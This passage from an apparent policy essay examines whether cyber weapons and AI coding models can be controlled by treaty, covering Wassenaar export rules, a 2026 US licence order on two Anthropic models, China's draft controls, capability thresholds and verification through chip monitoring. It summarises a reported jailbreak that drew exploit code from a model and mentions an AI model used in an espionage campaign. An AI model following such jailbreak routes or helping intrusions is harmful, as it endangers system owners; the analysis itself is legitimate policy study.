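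The know-how clause caused most of the trouble. A researcher who explains to a foreign software company how to exploit a flaw in its product is passing on know-how for developing intrusion software. US law also treats sharing such know-how with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague in the same office. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of May 2015 would have required licences for every destination except Canada, and officials would normally have refused them for products with zero-day capabilities.

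Companies, trade associations and members of Congress sent more than 264 comments. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University warned of a "chilling effect" on research. Mulbry notes that the European Union had adopted the same Wassenaar text word for word in October 2014 without comparable opposition. So part of the American problem was how the department proposed to apply the definition. But the objection about disclosure concerned the text itself, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate it.

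In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both exemptions depend on why the information is shared and who receives it, because the exchange has to involve the people responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident. The members also narrowed the control on software. It had covered anything that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and they limited it to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. They also exempted programs that only install updates with the owner's permission.

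The later American rule, which took effect in March 2022, relied even more on users and purposes. It created an exception that lets companies export most of these products without a licence. The exception generally excludes government customers in a group of countries that includes China and Russia, and covers private customers there only in limited cases, such as vulnerability disclosure. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

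Wassenaar is therefore evidence against the strongest version of premise 4. Dozens of governments agreed on a definition of attack tools, and after eight years of revision the United States could apply it without stopping security research. They did this by adding conditions about recipients, purposes and permission, because the technical description could not separate a researcher from an attacker. Governments can impose such conditions on a sale because officials can ask about the customer, but a ban on making or owning the tools would apply even where there is no customer.

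The control also does not limit what a member's own agencies build or use. China and Israel are not members, and members can license sales that others condemn. The British arms company BAE Systems, criticized for selling surveillance technology to Saudi Arabia and other Arab states, replied that it had followed Danish export law.

Whether the control covers an AI system depends on the words "specially designed". On an ordinary reading, exploit_agent meets that description because someone built it to generate exploits, but Claude Mythos Preview does not, because according to Anthropic its cyber skill was a by-product of general training. The control would therefore cover a crude attack program but not the much more capable model that could write a better one.

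### The US directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls directly to AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

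The order was an "is-informed letter", which lets the department tell a single company that particular exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that a product would reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls it unprecedented to use those grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in the world.

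Accounts differ on what led to the export controls. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique was little more than giving Fable 5 a particular program's code and telling it to fix the flaws. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a more serious method that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find zero-days and write exploits. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls.

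Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the method came from researchers at Amazon, who got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026) reports that the head of a cybersecurity company also described the research as defensive.

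On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending what Cyber Security News called an 18-day standoff. The site's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter lifting the controls. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

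The directive defined clearly what it covered by naming two products. But it covered much harmless use, since most of Fable 5's users were not doing security work. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the directive also left out several models that could do what had alarmed the government. A list of product names suits an emergency order, which officials can change within days, but a treaty with such a list would need renegotiating after every major release.

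The directive also raised the question of what counts as exporting a model. Someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, but the model never moves. The letter treated this as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's powers to cover such use. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

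### China's draft export controls

China has proposed a different answer. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Two concern cyber operations by name. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. In 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview on the site of the state news agency Xinhua, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the technology it would prohibit could help attack critical infrastructure and government systems, and would be dangerous in the hands of groups outside any state's control.

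Defenders gain more from finding flaws than from generating malware, so it makes sense to treat the two differently, but a general-purpose coding model can do both. The draft deals with such models mainly through size and performance. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any of three conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

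| Treatment in the draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code; models trained on the state's "core data" |
| Licence required | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery; core technology of models above the thresholds; installing a restricted model abroad |
| Automatic licence or similar | Releasing AI technology as open source; installing a restricted model in a company's own cloud abroad |
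| Not controlled | Foreign use through an app, website or programming interface; technology that is already public |

The draft's exemptions matter more than its thresholds. 荣 reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 has closed weights. The public-domain exemption covers the open versions of the other two, as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the size threshold but ranks in the top ten. By the same reasoning, it would cover GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The draft would therefore put a lighter burden on models that anyone can download and retrain than on models whose developers can still supervise them.

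The exemptions are a weakness only if the aim is to keep attackers from getting capable models. The ministry also wants to encourage open-source development and keep important technology under Chinese control, and the exemptions serve the first aim well. However, an American directive treated remote access to a model as an export, while the Chinese draft explicitly excludes it. An agreement between the two governments to "control exports of dangerous models" would mean very little until they settled whether remote access counts as an export.

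### Capability thresholds

Product names go out of date, and size is a poor guide to what a model can do because better training methods let developers get more skill from the same number of parameters or computing operations. A negotiator might therefore prefer to define a controlled model by its performance in a test. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September, is based on a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems. Two governments would probably disagree about how many systems are enough and what counts as well protected, so a treaty would need numbers.

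Suppose a treaty in April 2026 had covered every model that wrote exploits at least as well as Mythos Preview, the best at the time. It would not have covered GLM-5.3, which later built 50 complete exploits on ExploitBench to Mythos Preview's 56. Any threshold will have models just below it, but here that small difference would have decided whether the public could download a model with nearly the same skill.

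Test results also depend on how people run the test. Claude Opus 4.8 has OSS-Fuzz scores of 38.5% and 61.5% in different Anthropic documents. If a treaty set the limit at 50%, Anthropic could cite the lower score to argue that the model was legal, and a rival government could cite the higher one to argue that it wasn't. The software around a model can also raise its score, which would give developers a reason to submit their models with weak set-ups. A treaty would therefore have to specify that software as well as the tasks.

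Ordinary progress in coding creates a more lasting problem for a ban based on test scores. The success rate on the Firefox test rose from 8.8% for Opus 4.8 to 52.4% for Opus 5. A limit halfway between those figures would have allowed Opus 4.8 and banned Opus 5, though both are general coding models. Within a few releases, a fixed limit would cover nearly every leading model, including those that companies use mainly to write software, and few governments would keep a ban that took those tools away.

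A moving limit, such as China's top-ten criterion, stays narrow, but it releases a model from control once ten better ones exist, even though the older model is still as useful to an attacker. Such a limit makes sense for protecting a technological lead. It would make sense for safety only if defenders fixed the flaws the model could find while it was still controlled, and the patching record of open-source projects gives little reason to expect that.

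Still, a threshold could track skill at writing exploits more closely than skill at coding. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equal at coding, but a limit of 60% on the Firefox test would have covered Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview and left out Opus 5. It would also have given developers a reason to restrain their models' exploit-writing in particular. Negotiators would have to replace the test regularly, because models will soon score near 100% on it, as GPT-6 Astra already does on ExploitBench.

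A capability threshold looks usable for deciding which models need precautions, but poor for defining a forbidden weapon. If models above the threshold were banned, the rule would block more useful programming tools as models got better at coding. If developers instead had to add safeguards and limit the cyber functions to vetted users, they could keep selling the model for ordinary programming. A licence requirement would fall between the two. Mayer Brown notes that the US Commerce Department could publish one for the whole industry once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it.

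### Rules on conduct and effects

All of these definitions depend on permission and purpose, and some scholars would start there. The Stimson Center recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies, and cites an interview study of experts by Thomas Reinhold, Helene Pleil and Christian Reuter in support. It also prefers several agreements on specific threats over one general treaty. UN members have already accepted voluntary norms of conduct for cyberspace.

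The simplest rule on conduct would forbid anyone to enter or interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission. Most countries' criminal law already contains something like this. It would let the maintainer and the hired tester send the OpenBSD input but forbid the intruder to send the same input. It would cover break-ins with stolen passwords as well as those with zero-days. Nobody would have to amend the text when a better model appears, or decide whether a coding agent is a weapon.

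Such a rule would still cover some harmless acts, such as a researcher testing a stranger's website without permission to report a flaw. It would not cover preparation, so a government could spend years collecting zero-days and training agents on copies of a rival's power grid without breaking the rule. Because the rule would also forbid espionage, which nearly all states practise, they would probably negotiate a rule about effects instead, such as a ban on disrupting hospitals or electricity supplies. Volt Typhoon could have complied with such a ban for its entire known history, because it had not yet disrupted anything.

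Treaties can restrict how weapons are used, although Rosenzweig rejected this approach, saying "you can't have a post-use arms control treaty". The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of poison gas while allowing states to keep it. The later Chemical Weapons Convention covers dual-use materials by defining a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a factory may hold a toxic chemical for peaceful ends if the type and quantity fit those ends. Quantity helps inspectors judge the purpose of a chemical, but it would help much less with software, since one copy of an exploit is enough to attack every vulnerable machine.

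Premise 4 is therefore mostly right about bans on exploits, tools and models, but wrong about rules on use. States can say clearly enough that nobody may shut down a hospital's computers. Such a rule is harder to enforce, because the victim has to establish who carried out the attack and whether a government ordered it, and by then the damage has occurred. If exploits, tools or models were banned instead, inspectors could in principle look for them before an attack.

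Agents that act without orders also make intent hard to judge. If a company's agent breaks into a hospital during a badly configured test, a rule against deliberate attacks does not apply, and a government that attacked deliberately could claim a similar accident. A strict rule on effects would hold the operator responsible in both cases. Governments could also regulate how developers work, for example by requiring them to disconnect test systems from the internet before running an agent trained to attack. A regulator can define that duty precisely and check compliance before anyone is harmed, but it can check only the companies it has the power to inspect.

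## Why compliance is hard to check

A regulator can inspect companies in its own country, but not a rival government. States that agree to limit cyber operations therefore need a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Premise 5 is that they have no effective way to do this that they would all accept. A government could go a long way towards proving its compliance by letting its rivals read every computer it owns, but no government would do that.

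### Detection and disclosure

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit many technologies, including missiles, warships and nuclear material. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether dual use blocks an agreement depends on two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The two political scientists judge it by physical appearance, whether the military and civilian versions are developed differently, how states deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring the parties need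 to detect cheating.

Integration, meaning how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy, tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. The more widely a state uses a technology, the more secrets an inspector can learn by examining it. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory may learn about the power systems of other drones and where to aim in a war.

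| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring, and it reveals little. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects: inspectors need close access, but states can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Modest prospects: inspections would reveal a lot, but states can often watch from outside. Examples: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": inspectors need close access and would learn too much. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970 |

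In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors to steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear industry. But they raised no concern about secrets outside that industry, and West Germany eventually accepted inspections. If reactors had been in every factory and barracks, inspections would have risked exposing far more secrets.

### Why a missile freeze failed in 1964 and limits succeeded later

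In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence already knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but had noted in a 1962 estimate that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so a rocket on a pad might carry a satellite or a warhead. The Americans therefore demanded extensive inspections of both programmes, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

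By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles looked different. Space rockets had grown larger, still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment above ground, while the military had begun to put its missiles in hardened underground silos. US analysts could tell the programmes apart in a 1971 estimate. In the arms talks of that decade, Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits that each could check from a distance.

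Historians have other explanations for the change. Both governments wanted to reduce nuclear risks after the Cuban missile crisis, their arsenals had become roughly equal, and reconnaissance satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets, not to better cameras. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because observers can learn from a silo only if they can see it.

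In the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite this way can also wreck it. Armies and businesses were also starting to depend on satellites for many purposes. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that inspections might help, but that what they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

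### How strong the evidence is

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Because some changed category over time, they counted 29 episodes. Five fell in the dead zone, and only one of those, biological weapons since 1953, produced an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Cyber weapons count as a single episode, from 1969 to 2020, in which states considered limits but never agreed on any.

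The pattern fits the theory well, but the two researchers made the classifications themselves. They rated each property as high or low, weighing the evidence case by case, and they knew how the negotiations had ended. The rocket and space cases fit the theory only because the researchers split them at 1970. They published their criteria and case studies, so others can check these judgements.

The treatment of cases without an agreement is also uneven. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the theory because no agreement limits them, but early firearms, which also had no agreement, count as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive. The same doubt applies to cyber weapons. States may have failed to agree because they could not check compliance or because they wanted to keep the weapons, and a single entry covering five decades cannot show which.

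AI models are not among the 24 technologies. The study excluded anything that only helps to make weapons or improves their performance, and a coding model arguably belongs in that group. Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that limits on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges", but this extends the theory to a technology they did not test.

### What coding models change

On a two-level scale of how easily compliance can be verified, cyber weapons already had the lower rating before coding agents existed. AI models cannot lower that rating further, but they can still remove clues that an observer might have used to check compliance.

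AI weakens verification most by making it faster to switch from defence to attack. A government that wanted more exploits used to need more people who could write them, and such people are scarce and take years to train. With a capable model, it can switch from repairing software to attacking it by changing the instruction. Development overlaps too, since the same improvements made Claude Mythos Preview better at both tasks. An agency's attack team and a software company can also run the same agent on the same kind of server. Specialised attack systems such as exploit_agent are easier to recognise, but a government that expected inspections could avoid keeping one.

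Even if inspectors could tell military from civilian use, they would still have to work out whether a military user was searching for software flaws to defend or to attack. A defence ministry has good reason to search its own software for them.

Cyber operations have also become more integrated with other work. The model that searches for security flaws may also write payroll software, legal documents and code for a weapons laboratory. Anyone inspecting how people use the model could see all of this work, and perhaps the model's parameters, or weights, which are among its developer's most valuable secrets.

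An AI agent works through written requests and commands, which the software around it can record, while a human researcher can find a flaw by reading code and thinking, and leave almost no trace. Whether the agent's record would help inspectors depends on who keeps it and what it contains.

### What inspectors would take home

Even if a government agreed to inspections, they could give its rival the means to attack it. In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks because malicious software can be written almost anywhere. The inspectors would then see the networks' vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them. A visit to a missile silo also shows inspectors where to aim, but they can't take the missile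 and use it, as they could with a copied exploit.

A government that honestly declared its stockpile of exploits would also destroy much of its value. A missile still works after inspectors have counted it, but a rival that has seen a zero-day can protect its own systems against it.

During the Cold War, governments could check compliance from outside by using satellites. The equivalent for computers is to break into the other side's networks, which an agreement banning unauthorised entry would prohibit. Borghard and Lonergan point out that satellites are passive, whereas a government that discovers an intruder cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, spying for other reasons or preparing an attack. In the case of Volt Typhoon, investigators needed years of evidence to judge what the group's quiet access was for.

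AI has made the dilemma worse since 2018 by making it easier to use what an inspector sees to plan an attack. This once took detailed access and skilled colleagues. Now a list of the programs on a network and their versions might be enough, because a model can compare the list with published patches and write exploits for any that are out of date.

Past agreements often settled for much less than full access, so the claim that inspectors would need access to every network is the weakest part of the argument that compliance is hard to check. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period. However, software does not pass through ports, and inspecting a few named buildings would not reveal what happens in others. Advanced chips are easier to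 monitor because few companies can make them and they fill large buildings that use a lot of power, so most proposals for checking AI agreements start with chips.

### A search of OpenBSD, measured in chip-hours

Monitors watching chips could notice a search for vulnerabilities only if it took enough computing to stand out. The OpenBSD search in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw consisted of a thousand runs. Carlini and colleagues put the total cost at under $20,000, and the search also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

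Rental prices show roughly how much computing $20,000 buys. An index of completed rentals put the price of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, $20,000 buys about 7,300 chip-hours, or 38 days on a server with eight chips. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it buys about 5,700. Newer chips cost more but do more work in an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 in late November, so the same money buys about 2,100 chip-hours.

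The figure of 7,300 is a rough upper bound, because the price of using a model normally covers more than chips. It could still be too low if the chips cost much less than the index price, since two companies can pay very different rates for the same capacity, as Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Anthropic's search also took place months before the date of these prices, possibly on other chips.

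All of this is minor compared with the size of the activities that monitors hope to detect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The lowest reasonable reading of that definition is 2,000 chips for 60 days. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical, since leading developers already work near that scale.

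| Activity | H100 chip-hours | Size relative to the OpenBSD search |
|---|---|---|
| The run that found the flaw | 18 | 1/400 |
| The whole OpenBSD search | 7,300 | 1 |
| 2,000 chips for 60 days | 2.9 million | about 400 |
| 100,000 chips for 60 days | 144 million | about 20,000 |

If Anthropic had paid half the index price, the search would have used twice as many chip-hours, which is still only about 1/200 of the amount that counts as large-scale. Monitors could also miss a small use of chips within a larger one. Even if they could measure the activity of a data centre with 10,000 chips to within 1%, which is a generous assumption, the margin of error over a month would be about 72,000 chip-hours, enough for ten searches like this one.

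A state's whole cyber programme would take more computing than a single search. Searching 400 programs as thoroughly as OpenBSD was searched would take as much computing as the smallest activity that counts as large-scale. But the searches are independent, so a government could spread them over many months and buildings. A large training run is harder to spread out because its chips have to exchange data constantly.

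### What the logs would show

Suppose an agreement allowed governments to search for flaws in order to repair them but not in order to attack, and one government let an inspector read the logs of the OpenBSD search. Like a maintainer's logs, they would show a request to find a flaw, the agent's tests and a report with an input that crashed the machine.

The searches might raise suspicion if they concentrated on equipment that the government does not use but its rival does, such as a foreign brand of water pump controller. It might also raise suspicion if the agent then built an exploit that hides from security software, since a repair does not require one. Neither sign is conclusive, because security companies study foreign products for their customers, and hired testers need attacks that a real defender might miss.

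The best evidence of whether a search for software flaws was defensive would be what the searcher did with the flaws it found. A defender reports them to the people who can fix them, whereas an attacker keeps them. But honest defenders also hold many unreported flaws, as Anthropic's backlog shows, so a government with a secret stock of exploits could claim to have a backlog too.

Logs of a break-in, such as those from the 2025 espionage campaign, would leave an inspector in little doubt that an attack had taken place. But a government could search for security flaws on the machines it had declared and attack from others, so the inspector would see only the searches, which are harmless on their own.

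An inspector who reads the logs also learns about the software flaws they describe and could exploit them immediately. The inspected government could reduce that danger by withholding the logs until each flaw had a patch, but the inspection would then come too late to help against an attack already under way.

### Watching training runs instead

Supporters of monitoring can accept all this and propose checking the training of general models instead. Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from general improvements, and developers train leading models on huge numbers of chips. If states limited how powerful a general model anyone could train, they would also limit its skill at cyber operations, without having to inspect any exploits. On this view, premise 1 is an advantage, even though it makes a ban on cyber tools so hard to write.

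Baker and colleagues describe how such checks could work. Governments would declare their large-scale AI computing. Monitors would then confirm that the declarations were true and that nobody was running large undeclared data centres. The evidence would come from six sources:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
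- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sources are largely independent, so a government that fooled one might not fool another. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but the hardware still needs a lot of research. Until that research is done, a determined state could probably get around it.

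Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) explains how a data centre could show that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. The data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. Monitors would repeat some of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, then show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, though inspectors could often use physical access in place of missing technology.

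The same register would do little against searches for vulnerabilities, because an amount of unregistered computing power far too small for a large training run can be more than enough for a search.

One of the survey's most promising ideas is for monitors to sort chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a great deal of data, whereas a model that answers requests mostly receives and sends text. The groups could therefore still run existing models but could not efficiently train a large new one together. This would help verify a limit on training, but it would not prevent a search for vulnerabilities, which only needs a running model. A single group of 128 H100s could repeat the OpenBSD search in about 57 hours.

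A limit on training would still slow the arrival of stronger cyber models. It would do less about existing models, because governments would keep theirs and people who had downloaded GLM-5.3 would keep their copies. Better training methods would also make the limit less effective over time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security magazine *War on the Rocks*, adds that a model can gain new abilities without more training when its users let it reason for longer.

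The limit would also hold back medicine, science and ordinary programming along with cyber operations. A government that is unwilling to give up its cyber operations has little reason to accept that harm to restrict them. States might accept the limit because they fear something worse, such as losing control of an AI system, but any restraint on cyber operations would then be a side effect.

### Watching the models that people use

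Rules for companies that host models might be easier to monitor. Baker and colleagues think states could verify, among other rules, a requirement to filter what users ask and check what a model produces. A service with millions of users needs many chips, so it is hard to hide. Monitors could test whether its cyber filters were running without knowing what any particular user had asked. Such a rule would hinder criminals and foreign agencies that rely on hosted models. It would not bind a government that runs a model on its own computers or gets vetted access from the company.

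Two of the six sources of evidence might detect even small uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and devices on the connections could keep a model's weights encrypted, so that only monitored chips could run it. Monitors would then know about every use of the model, however small. Scher and Thiergart propose securing the weights so well that they never leave one data centre, then watching that data centre closely. Either approach would close the gap that the chip-hours calculation reveals, provided that no copy of the model had ever escaped. Neither would work for open-weight models, and one stolen copy would defeat either. Even with perfect containment, monitors would know only that a search had taken place, not whether it was for defence or attack, because the logs look the same for both.

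### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography offers a way to check logs without revealing them. Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem for years. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman describes methods that let an inspector confirm that two warheads match without learning how they are built. She argues that a state could accept much closer monitoring if it could see for itself what the equipment did and did not collect.

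For AI, the equivalent is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that runs only programs both sides have approved. An approved program would examine the logs and release only a short answer, such as "compliant", so the inspector would never see the flaws. This would remove the worst part of the inspection dilemma if the hardware were secure, but Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

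A proof can keep the logs secret, but the program still needs a question that it can answer from them. It can determine whether a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations, but not whether any of a set of searches was meant for an attack, because that depends on plans that may not appear in the logs.

Negotiators could instead regulate conduct by requiring every government to register a hash of each flaw its models found, as Anthropic does, and to tell the maintainers about the flaw within 90 days. Sealed hardware could compare the register with the reports without revealing either. This looks technically possible, but it would turn a limit on attacks into a duty to give up zero-days, which intelligence agencies would resist. It would also cover only the computers each government had connected to the system. Flaws found on an undeclared server would never enter the register,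 and the available methods for counting chips are much too coarse to detect a single server.

Records kept by companies have a different weakness, which is that rival governments would doubt them. Anthropic or OpenAI could report how many vetted users had used their models' cyber functions, or hand over evidence of an attack, but Chinese officials would have to trust American companies that work with the US government. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese companies' records.

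### How better checks can make agreement harder

Each of these remedies solves one problem, but Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that the problems make one another worse. He starts with the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings.

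Daley describes a cycle that begins when a government that fears spying limits what monitors can see. This leaves the other side unsure whether the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because a rival can use models to infer more from the same data. Even a list of when a laboratory's chips were busy might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a government has to consider what its rival could infer with future models from data stored today.

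His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, which ought to be among the easiest AI agreements to check. The cycle would be shorter for cyber operations. Suppose monitors asked for a list of the software in a government laboratory. The government would remove the version numbers, since these would help an attacker choose exploits. The monitors could then no longer tell whether a program was a standard tool or a modified one, so they would ask for full copies, which would reveal more than the original list.

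Daley warns of this effect but does not measure its strength. He also thinks governments can slow the cycle by designing monitoring equipment that lets the inspected side verify what leaves the building, and by having experts from both sides test it before negotiations begin. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, though not against a hostile state. Scientists spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, he writes, governments would need to work much faster.

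Governments have sometimes escaped the cycle. They accepted nuclear inspections because inspectors could learn little beyond what they came to check, and they limited missiles once each side could recognise them from a distance. Large data centres have some of the same advantages, so checks on AI training and large hosted services may become practical if the hardware proves secure. Searches for vulnerabilities have neither advantage, because they can run on a few servers, they look like maintenance, and the vulnerabilities that would prove a violation can themselves be used in attacks.

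The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty never agreed on a number of inspections, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out the underground tests that they could not check. Governments could easily reach a similar agreement on AI, limiting the large training runs that monitors can see without restricting what their agencies do with the finished models.

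## Why states keep their cyber options, and what past cyber agreements achieved

The negotiators of 1963 wanted a complete test ban, but many governments may not want to restrict cyber operations at all. Premise 6 is that states prefer to keep the option of using them. By 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* had counted at least 29 governments with military or intelligence units for offensive cyber operations. Governments have several reasons to keep such units, and AI strengthens some reasons more than others.

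### What a government would give up

If states gave up cyber operations, their largest loss would be intelligence. By breaking into a rival's networks, a government can learn what the rival's ministers are planning, and since nearly all governments spy, few want a treaty that forbids it. Rogers (2010), in *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the US Air War College, argued that an exemption for spying would undermine any treaty on attack tools. An intruder who can copy a file can often delete it too, so a government could keep its attack tools by labeling them intelligence equipment.

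AI makes spying more rewarding because it helps governments analyze stolen data as well as break into systems. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude both copied the stolen data and sorted it. A government that no longer needs an analyst for every stolen archive can use more of what it steals.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Governments hide their exploits because disclosure ruins them, so they cannot count one another's stocks or tell whether equal limits would leave them equally strong. Borghard and Lonergan suggest that the skill of a government's operators may be easier to gauge than its stock of tools, but a treaty can hardly limit skill. Rogers expected governments to disclose their least effective tools, hide the rest and copy good ideas from other countries' declarations, in which case disclosure could start an arms race.

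AI models reduce the value of any single exploit. They help attackers find replacements and help defenders find and patch the same flaws, so a stockpile goes out of date sooner. A government might then be less reluctant to reveal a few exploits, but it would also have more reason to use the others quickly, before defenders patch the flaws.

Cyber operations are also easy to deny, unlike a missile strike, which the government responsible cannot plausibly blame on someone else. A government that breaks into a ministry's network can say nothing. Rogers noted that admitting an operation may cause embarrassment, invite retaliation in kind and help the victim recognise the government's methods. Governments can now also blame an operation on a runaway AI agent.

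Some states depend on computer networks more than others, so the benefits and drawbacks of a ban would differ between them. A country that runs its banks, hospitals and power supply through computers has more to lose from an attack. A poorer country with weaker armed forces may see cyber operations as its cheapest way to hurt a stronger opponent. The United States is both highly exposed and a leading attacker, and it has chosen to keep its freedom to attack. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) notes that the Defense Department promised that year to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", which may mean inside other countries' networks.

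For now, AI gives governments reasons to hold back from agreements, whether or not they have access to the strongest restricted models. Those with access have a lead they may not want to negotiate away. Those without it can download a model such as GLM-5.3 and get skills they would otherwise have to spend years teaching people.

Finally, criminals do not sign treaties, and neither do the contractors and volunteers who sometimes work for governments. A state that gave up its own operations would still face ransomware, and AI agents now let one person attack dozens of organisations. An agreement between governments would therefore improve each one's safety less than a missile treaty would. But the growth of crime also gives governments a reason to cooperate against criminals, even while they spy on each other.

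### When cheating pays

Even a government that would like all sides to stop has to ask whether the others will keep their word. Suppose a state has signed an agreement and is considering a secret violation. On a simple view, it has reason to comply if

p × L > G

where G is what it would gain by cheating, L is what the penalty would cost it, and p is the chance that the penalty follows. L can include sanctions, retaliation and the collapse of an agreement that the state wanted to keep.

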